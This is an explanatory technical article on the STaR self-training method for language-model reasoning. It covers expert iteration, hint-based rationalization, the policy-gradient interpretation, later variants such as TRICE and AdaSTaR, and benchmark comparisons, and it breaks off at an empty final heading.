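# STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner: training a language model on its own correct reasoning

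## The problem STaR addresses and its roots in expert iteration

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is a method for training a language model on its own step-by-step reasoning. The model attempts a large set of questions, an automatic check keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and training on those attempts produces a better model for the next pass. When the model gets a question wrong, it is given the correct answer in the prompt and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and Google Research introduced the method in *STaR* (2022).

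### Rationales, prompting and fine-tuning

A language model can answer a question directly, or it can write out intermediate steps first. These steps are called a rationale or, in many papers, a "chain of thought". For example, CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset of everyday questions, includes a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. The choices are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market. A model might write that the place has to hold groceries before the shopper pays and that a grocery cart fits best of these choices, then answer "grocery cart".

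Few-shot prompting is the easy way to get a model to write rationales. The model's input includes a handful of worked examples before the new question, and the model continues the pattern. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning adjusts them by training the model further on a chosen set of examples. If the examples contain rationales, the model learns to write them. If they contain only questions and final answers, the procedure is called direct fine-tuning, and the model learns to answer straight away.

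### The dilemma in 2022

By early 2022 there was fairly good evidence that rationales help language models. Models trained on written-out arithmetic could add numbers perfectly at the lengths they had practised, while models trained on bare answers could not. But fine-tuning on rationales took many thousands of examples, which people had to write by hand. Rajani and colleagues, in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), had done this for CommonsenseQA, using explanations written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Repeating this for every interesting problem was impractical. A program can generate rationales from a template, but only for tasks like addition, where the programmer already has a general solution or at least reasonable heuristics.

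Few-shot prompting with rationales avoided the expense and beat prompting without them, but it generally fell well short of direct fine-tuning on a large dataset. GPT-J, the open 6-billion-parameter model that Zelikman and colleagues started from, scored 36.6% on CommonsenseQA with few-shot rationales and 60.0% after direct fine-tuning. Anyone with many questions and an answer key therefore had to choose between a model that reasoned in writing and a model that got more questions right.

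STaR gets around this by having the model write its own rationales and keeping only those whose final answer matches the known one, a rule called the answer filter. It needs about ten worked rationales to start, plus a large set of questions with known answers (9,741 in the CommonsenseQA training set). Answer keys are much easier to obtain than rationales.

STaR relies on the assumption, stated in the paper, that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that don't. This is plausible on average but clearly false in individual cases, since a random guesser has a 20% chance of passing the filter on a five-way multiple-choice question. The filter cannot detect false positives, which are rationales that reach the correct answer through faulty or irrelevant reasoning.

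### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had already described this loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, as a training scheme called expert iteration. They tried it on Hex, a board game in which two players place stones on a hexagonal grid, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides.

The scheme has two players in a different sense, an expert and an apprentice. The expert is slow. In the Hex experiments it was Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that simulates thousands of continuations from the current position (10,000 per move, here) and picks the move it has explored most. The apprentice is a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a move immediately, with no lookahead at all. Each round goes like this:

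1. The apprentice plays against itself to generate positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records its preferred move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's moves.
4. The search procedure takes on the new apprentice as a guide, so that it spends its simulations on promising moves.

Step 4 makes this more than imitation, because the trained network strengthens the expert by guiding its tree search. Guided search won 97% of its games against plain tree search, while doubling the number of simulations in plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. The stronger expert then supplies better examples to the next apprentice, and the cycle repeats. The final agent, which started with no knowledge of good play, beat MoHex 1.0, a former Olympiad champion program.

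Anthony and colleagues also explain that the speed of learning depends on how far the improved expert outperforms the current apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. The gap between expert and apprentice caps what the apprentice can gain in a round, so if the expert is barely better, the loop slows to a halt no matter how good the imitation is.

### From board games to proofs

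The nearest precursor to STaR applied expert iteration to formal mathematics. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) worked with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They used a language model with 774 million parameters to propose proof steps in a best-first search, which expanded up to 512 points in the proof and sampled eight candidate steps at each. They then fine-tuned the same base model on data from the successful searches and used the resulting model for the next round.

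After eight rounds, the model proved 62.6% of held-out theorems in one attempt, up from 56.3%. The loop also worked better than using the same amount of computing on search alone. It needed no human proofs for the statements it practised on, and STaR is designed to do something very similar with rationales.

The proof system, however, also relied on a learned value function, a part of the model that estimates how promising an unfinished attempt is (here, by predicting how short the remaining proof will be). Dead ends inside successful searches served as negative examples for that estimate. The approach can't be applied to the question about grapes, because it required problems written in Lean. Zelikman and colleagues list its other requirements as direct checking of proofs, many samples per problem, a separate value function, and a starting model that had already trained on a lot of mathematics.

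### How STaR fits the pattern

| Part | Hex, Anthony and colleagues | Proofs, Polu and colleagues | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Tree search with the network as guide | Best-first search with the model as guide | The model's own sampling plus the answer filter |
| Apprentice | Neural network without lookahead | Language model proposing proof steps | Language model working from the question alone |
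| Test of success | Winning the game | Lean's check of the whole proof | Match with the known final answer |
| Learned value function | In some versions | Yes | No |
| Change between rounds | Better network, so better search | Better model and value estimates, so better search | Better model, same filter |
| Start of each training run | From scratch | Same base model | Same base model |

STaR resembles expert iteration in its overall cycle. A procedure produces examples that are better on average than the model's raw output, the model trains on them, and the improved model helps produce the next batch. Zelikman and colleagues call expert iteration an inspiration, and they put "expert" in quotation marks when they apply it to their own filter.

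STaR has an "expert" only in a loose sense. In expert iteration, tree search can find a strong move that the network would never have played. STaR's expert only keeps or discards the model's single attempt at each question. It has no lookahead and compares no alternatives, so its only advantage over the apprentice is that it discards failures. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), which presents a version of expert iteration without search trees, still defines the expert as a planning algorithm that discovers improvements to the current policy. By that definition, an expert must plan even if it doesn't use a tree, and the basic STaR loop has no planner.

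Only the sampling half of STaR's expert improves each round, because the model does; the filter makes the same comparison every time. A fixed filter can't drift the way a learned judge might, but this one also can't give partial credit or distinguish a sound argument from one that reaches the right answer by luck. Lean would reject a proof with an invalid middle step, whereas STaR trains on a rationale with one whenever the final answer is correct.

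STaR has a second component, rationalization, because its expert is weak. Once the model has solved every training question it can, filtering adds nothing new and the loop stalls. In rationalization, the model generates a rationale with the correct answer as a hint and is then trained on that rationale with the hint removed. This restores the expert's advantage, because the expert works with information the apprentice won't have.

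The paper credits that idea to Rajani and colleagues, who had trained a language model to write explanations for CommonsenseQA both with and without the answer in its input. They called the version with the answer "rationalization". Their results gave little reason to expect much from it. The two kinds of explanation were often identical, or differed only in word order or in which answer choice they named, and people who read only the explanation could pick the right answer 42% of the time with either kind. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, questions whether the explanation model depended on the answer at all. STaR uses rationalizations as training data to help the model learn to reach the answer, whereas the earlier ones served to justify an answer already chosen.

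### Expert iteration against PPO

STaR is a simplified relative of reinforcement learning, so a full reinforcement-learning algorithm might do much better. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this for the models of the time by comparing expert iteration with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. PPO estimates how much better or worse each sampled answer did than expected and adjusts the weights in small steps to match, so the model learns from wrong answers as well as right ones.

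The models were Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the tests were GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of math word problems. Expert iteration sampled 96 solutions per training question, removed wrong and duplicate solutions, fine-tuned the base model on the rest, and repeated this until the score stopped rising. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly with one attempt each, first for the 7B model and then for the 13B. The PPO column shows the version that rewarded only the final answer.

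| Test and starting point | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning on worked solutions | 41 / 48 | 48 / 53 | 44 / 51 |
| GSM8K, few-shot prompting only | 5 / 3 | 31 / 40 | 32 / 41 |
| SVAMP, few-shot prompting only | 6 / 5 | 58 / 69 | 44 / 51 |

Expert iteration did better than PPO in most cases, by a wide margin on SVAMP, but PPO scored a point higher on GSM8K without the worked solutions. When both started from the fine-tuned models, PPO peaked after about 60,000 sampled solutions, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day to train, because PPO's memory requirements slowed it down.

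Havrilla and colleagues think the methods performed so similarly because neither explored much. After light ordinary fine-tuning, a 7B model could already solve 76% of GSM8K questions at least once in 96 tries. PPO raised that model's figure to 80%. Expert iteration, which drew its first samples from a model with twice as much fine-tuning, also reached 80%. Training mostly made the models more reliable at producing solutions they could already sometimes find.

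This result applies to STaR's family of methods more than to STaR itself, because the experiment used no rationalization and drew 96 samples per question instead of one. It also dates from 2024, and later evidence goes against it, at least for a stronger model and a different algorithm. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compared its own reinforcement learning with ReST, a relative of STaR that trains only on the best samples. The reinforcement learning needed fewer samples.

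### Filtered data in later reasoning models

Reinforcement learning has since become the main method, with filtered self-generated rationales in a supporting role. The clearest public example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its first model, R1-Zero, was trained only by reinforcement learning, with no earlier fine-tuning on rationales. For math problems, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't, the same test STaR uses to filter rationales. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

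The team then used the filter in its older form, to select data for fine-tuning, at two stages of training the successor model, R1. First, they took thousands of reasoning prompts, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, tidied up the text, whereas STaR trains on rationales as the model wrote them. Fine-tuning on this set meant that reinforcement learning started from a model with more legible output. After that stage, the team sampled again, kept only correct solutions, and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions. Both rounds of fine-tuning began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, much as STaR goes back to its original model at every iteration. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*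 (2025), the larger Qwen 3 models from Alibaba and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed a similar recipe.

*Kimi k1.5* describes comparable uses. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on a small set of verified reasoning examples. They also expanded the fine-tuning data by sampling solutions and keeping the correct ones. To get shorter reasoning, they sampled eight solutions to each question and trained on the shortest correct one. They removed questions whose answers a model could easily guess, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a real solution.

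Many people use "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" as a synonym for STaR, and Havrilla and colleagues group STaR with several such methods under expert iteration. These methods all sample solutions, discard those with wrong answers and fine-tune on the rest. But rejection-sampling recipes usually omit STaR's rationalization step, so a question that no sample gets right adds no training data, and the common remedy is to draw more samples. The 600,000 reasoning examples in *DeepSeek-R1* came from this sort of recipe. For some of them, DeepSeek-V3 was given the correct answer, but only to judge finished solutions.

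## Running STaR step by step

Zelikman and colleagues set out STaR as Algorithm 1. One iteration goes like this:

1. Put the ten or so worked examples in front of every training question and have the current model write a rationale and an answer. In the first iteration, the current model is just the base model.
2. Keep the rationales whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again.
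4. Apply the answer filter to these hinted attempts too.
5. Delete the hint from every example that passed.
6. Fine-tune the original base model on both sets of examples. The result is the current model for the next iteration.

The loop ends when accuracy stops rising. Leaving out steps 3 to 5 gives STaR without rationalization. Step 6 starts from the base model, so only the rationales carry over from one iteration to the next.

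### What the hint looks like

Suppose the model wrongly answers "fruit market" to the CommonsenseQA question about grapes. The prompt for the second attempt labels the correct option, but the training example leaves that label out.

| | Hinted attempt | Stored training example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where do you put your grapes just before checking out? | Unchanged |
| Choices | mouth; grocery cart (CORRECT); supermarket; fruit basket; fruit market | mouth; grocery cart; supermarket; fruit basket; fruit market |
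| Model's text | The place has to hold groceries before checkout, and a cart fits best, so the answer is grocery cart | Unchanged |

The stored example does not indicate that the model was given the answer. Fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to produce the same rationale when given only the question.

For addition, the hint instead goes after the word "Target:", which normally ends the prompt. Without a hint, the model continues from there with a scratchpad that adds one pair of digits per line, from right to left, and keeps track of the carry. For 29 + 57, a hinted prompt would have 86 after "Target:", and the model would have to write out the scratchpad and arrive at 86 again. Zelikman and colleagues warn that there is no general recipe for turning an answer into a hint, and that doing so may be difficult for some tasks.

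The second filter is necessary because a model can still give the wrong answer after being shown the right one. It is a weaker check than the first because the model can also copy the answer even if its reasoning is wrong. In the addition experiments, a faulty scratchpad almost always led to a wrong sum, but less reliably when the model had the hint.

Chat models allow a more direct approach. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes a prompt that includes the correct answer and tells the model never to mention it. A further filter removes any response containing the word "hint".

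### Why filtering amounts to a reward

Zelikman and colleagues relate the loop to policy gradients, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO. These methods change a model's weights in the direction that raises its expected reward. Here the model reads a question x, writes a rationale r and gives an answer ŷ. The reward is 1 if ŷ equals the known answer y, and 0 otherwise. Over the whole training set, the expected reward is

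J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

E is the average over everything the model might write for question i, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. J is therefore the average number of training questions the model gets right.

That average weights each possible output by its probability p. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of J is

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(rᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ]

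The term ∇ log p is the direction ordinary fine-tuning follows to make a piece of text more likely. Multiplying it by 1 leaves a normal training example, and multiplying it by 0 has the same effect as deleting the example, which is what the answer filter does when the answer is wrong.

So the model never learns directly from its mistakes. This discards information but makes training stable, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains. With only good examples, the objective has an upper limit. If the objective also penalizes bad examples, it can keep improving without limit as they become less likely, and this can ruin the model.

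A true policy gradient method would sample attempts at random from the current model, take one training step and sample again. STaR instead picks close to the most likely word each time, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but the model explores little beyond the most likely line of reasoning. STaR also takes many training steps on one batch of rationales, and it applies those steps to the base model even though a later model wrote the rationales.

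*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives some reason to think that training on old samples is still sound. Its proof rewrites J as an average over samples from the old model, each weighted by u, the sample's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Because u is never less than 1 + log u, the fine-tuning objective is, up to constants, a lower bound on J. The bound is exact only when u is 1, so it gets looser as the new model moves away from the old one. The proof also assumes random samples, which STaR doesn't use.

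### Why a hint should help

Without a hint, the model draws rationales from p(r|x), the distribution of what it would write given only the question. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a hint gives access to p(r|x,y), the distribution of rationales given both the question and its answer, and that this may be a better place to search. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(r|x,y) = p(y|x,r) · p(r|x) / p(y|x)

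A rationale gains probability if it tends to lead to the right answer. Here is an invented example, for a hard question to which the model can write three kinds of rationale:

| Kind of rationale | Share of unhinted attempts | Chance of reaching the answer | Share given the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1% | 95% | 14% |
| Shallow | 29% | 20% | 86% |
| Hopeless | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Sound rationales that reach the right answer make up 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95% of all attempts, and shallow ones that reach it make up 0.29 × 0.20 = 5.8%, for a total of 6.75%. Keeping only these rationales raises the share that are sound from 1% to 0.95 / 6.75, or about 14%, but the other 86% or so are still shallow.

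Sampling without a hint and applying the answer filter would give the same 14%, because keeping only correct attempts also conditions on the answer. The advantage of a hint is that it reduces the number of attempts needed. Without one, it would take about 15 attempts to get a rationale that passes the filter, and STaR makes only one attempt per question. With a perfect hint, every attempt would produce a usable rationale.

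Real hints only approximate Bayes' rule, since a model that reads "CORRECT" beside an option isn't calculating it. The model might copy the answer onto a bad rationale, which would push the share of sound rationales below 14%, or include a relevant fact it would otherwise have missed, which would raise the share.

The mathematical results on this point assume exact conditioning. *RAVR* (2025) proves that knowing the answer raises the average quality of rationales, where quality means a rationale's chance of reaching that answer. In the example, the average would rise from 6.75% to about 31%. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) uses a broader measure of quality, so it must also assume that correctness and quality are not negatively correlated. If bad rationales were the most likely to reach the answer, conditioning on it could lower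 the average quality.

A more recent method, *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025), trains a model without the answer in its input to match, token by token, the predictions the same model makes when the answer is included.

Training on text the unhinted model would rarely write may also hurt performance. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge which of two responses was better. When they trained it on rationales written with the verdict already known, it did well on held-out comparisons from the same dataset but worse than the starting model on a different benchmark. They suspect that the hinted rationales didn't match the model's own way of reasoning, but they didn't test that explanation.

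### TRICE and the hard questions

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) treats the rationale as a latent variable, meaning that the model uses it to get from question to answer but the data doesn't contain it. Their method, TRICE, maximizes the average of log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the model's total probability of reaching the right answer across all rationales.

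The logarithm in TRICE's objective matters for hard questions. For a single question, the gradient of STaR's J equals p(y|x) times the gradient of log p(y|x). If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, that question has a hundredth of the influence under J that it has under TRICE's objective. Phan and colleagues argue that the model can therefore stop learning from questions it can't yet solve.

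TRICE keeps one rationale per question in memory, usually starting with one written from a hinted prompt. At each step, it samples a new rationale without a hint for each question in a small batch. The new rationale replaces the one in memory only if it is correct. The model then trains on the correct rationales in memory, so a question can still contribute when its new rationale is wrong. The full version also trains the model to make wrong rationales less likely, and gives them more weight as the model becomes more accurate.

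Phan and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, using Google's PaLM 2-M. The figures are percentages of test questions answered correctly.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Sampling four rationales and keeping correct ones | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE, full version | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| Tuning on answers only | 70.4 | 19.4 |

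TRICE beat STaR by a wide margin on both BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K, but plain sampling with a filter beat TRICE on GSM8K. By the end, TRICE had found a correct rationale for about 99% of training questions on each benchmark, while STaR had found one for 92% on BIG-Bench Hard and 80% on GSM8K.

Phan and colleagues did not quite test the original STaR, because they left the model's weights alone and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the input. Most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks also had just 150 training questions, and STaR practically memorized its rationales. Near-greedy sampling then reproduces the same rationales in the next iteration, which gives the model nothing new to learn from.

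Hints had mixed results. On GSM8K, filling the memory from hinted prompts slowed training and led to worse results, so the researchers used unhinted samples there. They also tried training a separate model to write rationales with the answer in view. In one run, it learned to imitate the unhinted model until near the end, then insert the correct answer. On a problem about renovating a house, its working arrived at a loss of $10,000, but its final answer was 70000.

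### Temperature and number of samples

Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Zelikman and colleagues kept it low and took one sample per question. When they tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 as an alternative to rationalization, the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with STaR's unhinted loop alone. More of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and on addition the scratchpads degenerated into nonsense. Generating ten samples per question also takes about ten times as long as generating one.

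That finding may be specific to GPT-J. Phan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and got some correct answers by luck, but most tasks still improved, perhaps because their base model was stronger. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) also draws several random samples per question instead of STaR's single greedy sample.

Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, tested the effect of sampling more answers per question, using newer models with 3 billion parameters. Going from two samples to five raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.0% on GSM8K, with about 4.4 times the computing, and from 74% to 75% on SVAMP, with about 1.4 times. Accuracy fell on their other four datasets, but the five-sample version also dropped rationalization there, so it's hard to say which change was responsible.

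### Worked examples in the prompt

Keeping the worked examples in the input during fine-tuning raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 60.9% to 68.8% without rationalization and from 69.9% to 72.5% with it. Zelikman and colleagues generally recommend doing so for at least part of training.

If the ten handwritten examples stay in the prompt during generation, later rationales stay close to their style. Dropping them after the first iteration shortens the prompts, reduces the compute needed for generation, and means the examples no longer limit the model. But the model then gradually gets worse at rationalization. Mixing some hinted examples into the training data can prevent this, but it risks teaching the model to repeat the hint.

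### Training steps per iteration

By default, STaR trains for 40 steps in the first iteration and increases the number by 20% in each later one. Each step uses 8 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Zelikman and colleagues found that a slow start led to better final models, which makes sense when the early rationales are few and poor. The growing schedule eventually takes a lot of compute, so they capped it on GSM8K at 7,912 steps, which it reached by the 30th iteration.

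Addition with rationalization was an exception. Hints produced many usable examples immediately, so the first iteration used 300 training steps, and each later iteration used 20 more than the last. Without rationalization, starting with 300 steps made the model overfit to one-digit sums.

A fixed schedule can also waste samples, because STaR attempts every question and doesn't use rationales that pass the filter beyond the number the schedule needs. Many later versions train on everything that passes. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, when each iteration continued from the previous model, both approaches averaged 75.9% accuracy over six datasets, but training on everything used less than half as much compute in total.

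### Restarting or continuing

Zelikman and colleagues restart from the base model to avoid overfitting. Koh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the last model and concluded that continuing is generally better. Their main results, in percent correct, were:

| Dataset | Restart | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 74.6 |
| CLadder (cause and effect) | 53.4 | 94.2 |
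| ANLI (whether one text follows from another) | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP | 71.0 | 71.5 |

The average gain is 8.4 points, but only 1.9 without CLadder. Every run used the same random seed, so a difference of a point or two could be noise. Even on CLadder, continuing from the last model doesn't reliably produce the gain. B-STaR, another variant that does this, scored 52.8% on CLadder.

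For versions that train on every correct rationale, continuing gained about 6 points on average even without CLadder, so it is probably the better default. For STaR's original schedule, the choice seems to matter little on most datasets.

### Which questions to sample

Easy questions pass the filter more often, so the model trains on them more often. Koh and colleagues found that over ten iterations on ARC-Challenge, the easiest questions entered training 10 to 13 times and the hardest only once or twice. Across their datasets, 91% of questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three iterations later.

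AdaSTaR changes the order in which the model attempts questions. For each question, it records the last iteration in which the model tried it and the share of attempts in that iteration that were correct. The model starts with the questions it tried least recently, and breaks ties by taking those with the lowest success rate first. Sampling stops as soon as there are enough correct rationales for the next round of training, which avoids generating a surplus.

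On its own, this rule gives a weak model too many hard questions, and more of the rationales that pass are then false positives. AdaSTaR therefore updates the records of only the m × α² questions nearest the front of the queue, where m is the number of questions the model has just tried and α is its training accuracy. With 400 questions and 50% accuracy, 100 get new records. The other 300, which tend to be easier, keep their old records and soon come up again. At 90% accuracy, 324 get new records, so the easier questions repeat much less.

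Without this correction, average accuracy over the six datasets fell from 77.8% to 68.3%, mostly because accuracy on CLadder dropped to 52.4%. Ordering questions by waiting time alone gave an average of 75.9%, no better than random sampling.

The complete method had the best accuracy on five datasets and tied for best on GSM8K, although its lead was never more than 1.6 points. On average, it used 58.6% less training compute than the most accurate competing method on each dataset, with savings from 19.2% to 93.7%. Some less accurate methods used even less compute. On ARC-Challenge, for example, continuing from the last model and training on every correct rationale took about a fifth less compute than AdaSTaR and scored two points lower.

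## Results on arithmetic, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, and when the loop fails to start

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J with arithmetic, everyday multiple-choice questions and grade-school word problems. The scores are now outdated. GPT-J reached 10.7% on GSM8K in 2022, and a newer model half its size reached 76% with much the same loop in 2025. The gaps between STaR and other ways of training the same model are still informative, although some are less reliable than they look.

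### Arithmetic

The task was to add two numbers of the same length, from one to five digits. The researchers generated 50,000 random sums, spread evenly across the lengths, and drew 10,000 of them for each iteration. Each prompt included ten worked scratchpads for sums of the same length as the problem. At first, even with the scratchpads, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones.

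After 16 iterations of STaR, GPT-J got 89.5% of all sums right. GPT-J trained instead for 5,000 steps on 10,000 sums with bare answers got 76.3%. The comparison isn't even, because STaR drew a new set of sums every iteration and so used more of them. But if the 89.5% comes from the run with hints, the final model trained for only about 600 steps under that run's schedule.

Rationalization clearly sped up learning. One iteration with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and the model went on to learn several lengths at once, though not equally well. Without hints, it stayed poor at each length until it was good at the one before. This would be expected from the answer filter, because a model that can't add two-digit numbers writes no correct scratchpads for them, so it trains on one-digit sums until some of that skill carries over.

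In another experiment, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training data shortly before the 20th iteration, keeping the number of examples per iteration fixed. Accuracy on the original lengths quickly improved, and the model solved many sums with 9 and 10 digits, lengths it had never trained on. Training also became less stable, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### CommonsenseQA

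CommonsenseQA is a harder test of the filter because an answer can be right without any reasoning. Picking the option whose meaning is closest to the question gets about 30%, compared with 20% for a random guess. People get only 89%, partly because some questions are ambiguous. One asks where Billy might have been while he drank coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the official answer is the train station.

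These are GPT-J's scores on CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, in percent correct:

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Few-shot prompting with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with rationalization beat direct fine-tuning by 12.5 points. It also came within half a point of a directly fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large and scored 73.0%. Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 55.6% with few-shot rationales alone.

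Without hints, the final model trained on 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA training questions. Adding hints raised this to 86.7%, made up of 78.2% that the model had solved unaided and 8.5% that it had solved with a hint. Training on hinted rationales therefore seems to have helped the model solve more questions without a hint.

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result. The CommonsenseQA scores come from the 1,221 questions of the development set, not the withheld test set. Choosing the best of many iterations on the same questions used for the score tends to overstate a method's accuracy. With 1,221 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. The half-point gap to GPT-3 is only six questions, well within that margin. The 3.7-point gain from rationalization is probably real but could be a good deal smaller, and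 the 12.5-point lead over direct fine-tuning is too large to be explained by sampling error.

But part of that lead comes from keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. When the researchers left them out, STaR without rationalization beat direct fine-tuning by less than a percentage point.

### GSM8K

GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, each requiring two to eight calculations. STaR nearly doubled the score of direct fine-tuning, even though the version without hints found usable rationales for only a quarter of the training problems. The resulting model still got nine in ten test problems wrong.

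Rationalization made almost no difference on GSM8K. It supplied about 37 of the training problems (0.5%), and the score rose by 0.6 points, or about eight test problems. The run with hints also had 46 iterations, compared with 36 for the run without, so the hints may not have caused even that small gain. Zelikman and colleagues don't explain why hinted attempts so rarely passed the filter on GSM8K. A likely reason is that a model can justify a CommonsenseQA answer such as "grocery cart" with one plausible sentence, but to justify a numerical answer it has to write calculations that produce that number.

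### Re-runs on newer models

Koh and colleagues ran plain STaR next to direct fine-tuning on models from 2024. The last column compares the total training compute.

| Dataset | Model | Direct fine-tuning | STaR | Compute for STaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 120 times as much |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4 | 71.6 | 50 times |
| CLadder | Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0 | 53.4 | 22 times |
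| ANLI | Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2 | 61.0 | 16 times |
| SVAMP, no hints | Llama 3.2 3B | 57.0 | 71.0 | 17 times |
| GSM8K, no hints | Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.0 | 76.0 | 2.3 times |

The large gain on CommonsenseQA has gone. A lead of 0.4 points is about five questions out of 1,140, for 120 times the compute. Direct fine-tuning did better still when the researchers sampled five answers per question and took the most common one, which gave 76.4%. On ANLI, STaR lost, and it lost again with the larger Gemma 7B, by 62.4% to 66.0%. On the two sets of math problems it kept a lead of 14 or 15 points. (GSM8K comes with written solutions, but Koh and colleagues left them out of direct fine-tuning, so both methods learned from the same questions and answers.)

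These are single-seed runs, and the table shows each method at its best point in training, so the small gaps mean little. The baseline is a bigger worry. *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, a paper on filtering rationales with follow-up questions, includes a comparison that overlaps with the results of Koh and colleagues in one cell, Gemma 7B on ARC-Challenge.

| Source | Direct fine-tuning | STaR |
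|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 49.2 | 82.0 |
| *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (2024) | 85.6 | 82.3 |

The STaR scores are almost identical, but the scores for direct fine-tuning differ by 36 points. Whether STaR scores 33 points higher than direct fine-tuning or 3 points lower therefore depends on how well the simpler method was tuned and prompted. Koh and colleagues' own results support this, since adding eight worked examples with rationales to the directly fine-tuned model's prompt raised its score from 49.2% to 76.6%.

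In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, direct fine-tuning beat STaR in all six comparisons, across three multiple-choice datasets and two models. On CommonsenseQA, direct fine-tuning scored 80.2% and STaR 76.2% with Llama 3 8B, and 84.4% and 77.6% with Gemma 7B. The widest gaps were on ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate-school entrance exams, where STaR trailed by 19 points with Llama and 24 with Gemma. Gemma did no better on ReClor after STaR than with few-shot prompting.

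These results suggest that STaR's advantage over direct fine-tuning is real for math but doubtful for multiple choice. The comparison by Phan and colleagues fits this pattern, with STaR far ahead of answer-only tuning on GSM8K and behind it on BIG-Bench Hard. A fairly simple explanation is that a word problem with six calculations is very hard to answer without writing down intermediate results. Many multiple-choice questions depend on a single fact or association, so writing out the reasoning helps less.

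### When the loop cannot start

In all of these runs, the base model got some answers right at the start. If it gets none right, the first iteration has nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues saw this with GPT-2, an older and weaker model from OpenAI, which couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic. They concluded that the base model's initial few-shot accuracy has to be above chance.

Average accuracy can mislead about whether the loop will start. GPT-J got almost no sums of three or more digits right, but it could start from the one-digit sums. High chance accuracy is also a problem, because half of all guesses on yes-or-no questions pass the filter and add poor rationales to the training data. On CLadder, which consists of yes-or-no questions, plain STaR reached 53.4%, barely better than chance.

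Llama 3.2 3B's failure on GSM8K is harder to explain. Koh and colleagues found that no STaR-style method could improve it, while Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of the same size with stronger mathematical training, did improve. They attributed the failure to the task being too hard for the base model. That can't be the full explanation, since GPT-J improved on the same dataset starting from 3.1%. Koh and colleagues' settings differed from those used for GPT-J in several ways, including a much higher sampling temperature and ten times the learning rate. Nobody seems to have tested whether either of these caused the failure.

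### RL-STaR: how good the base model has to be

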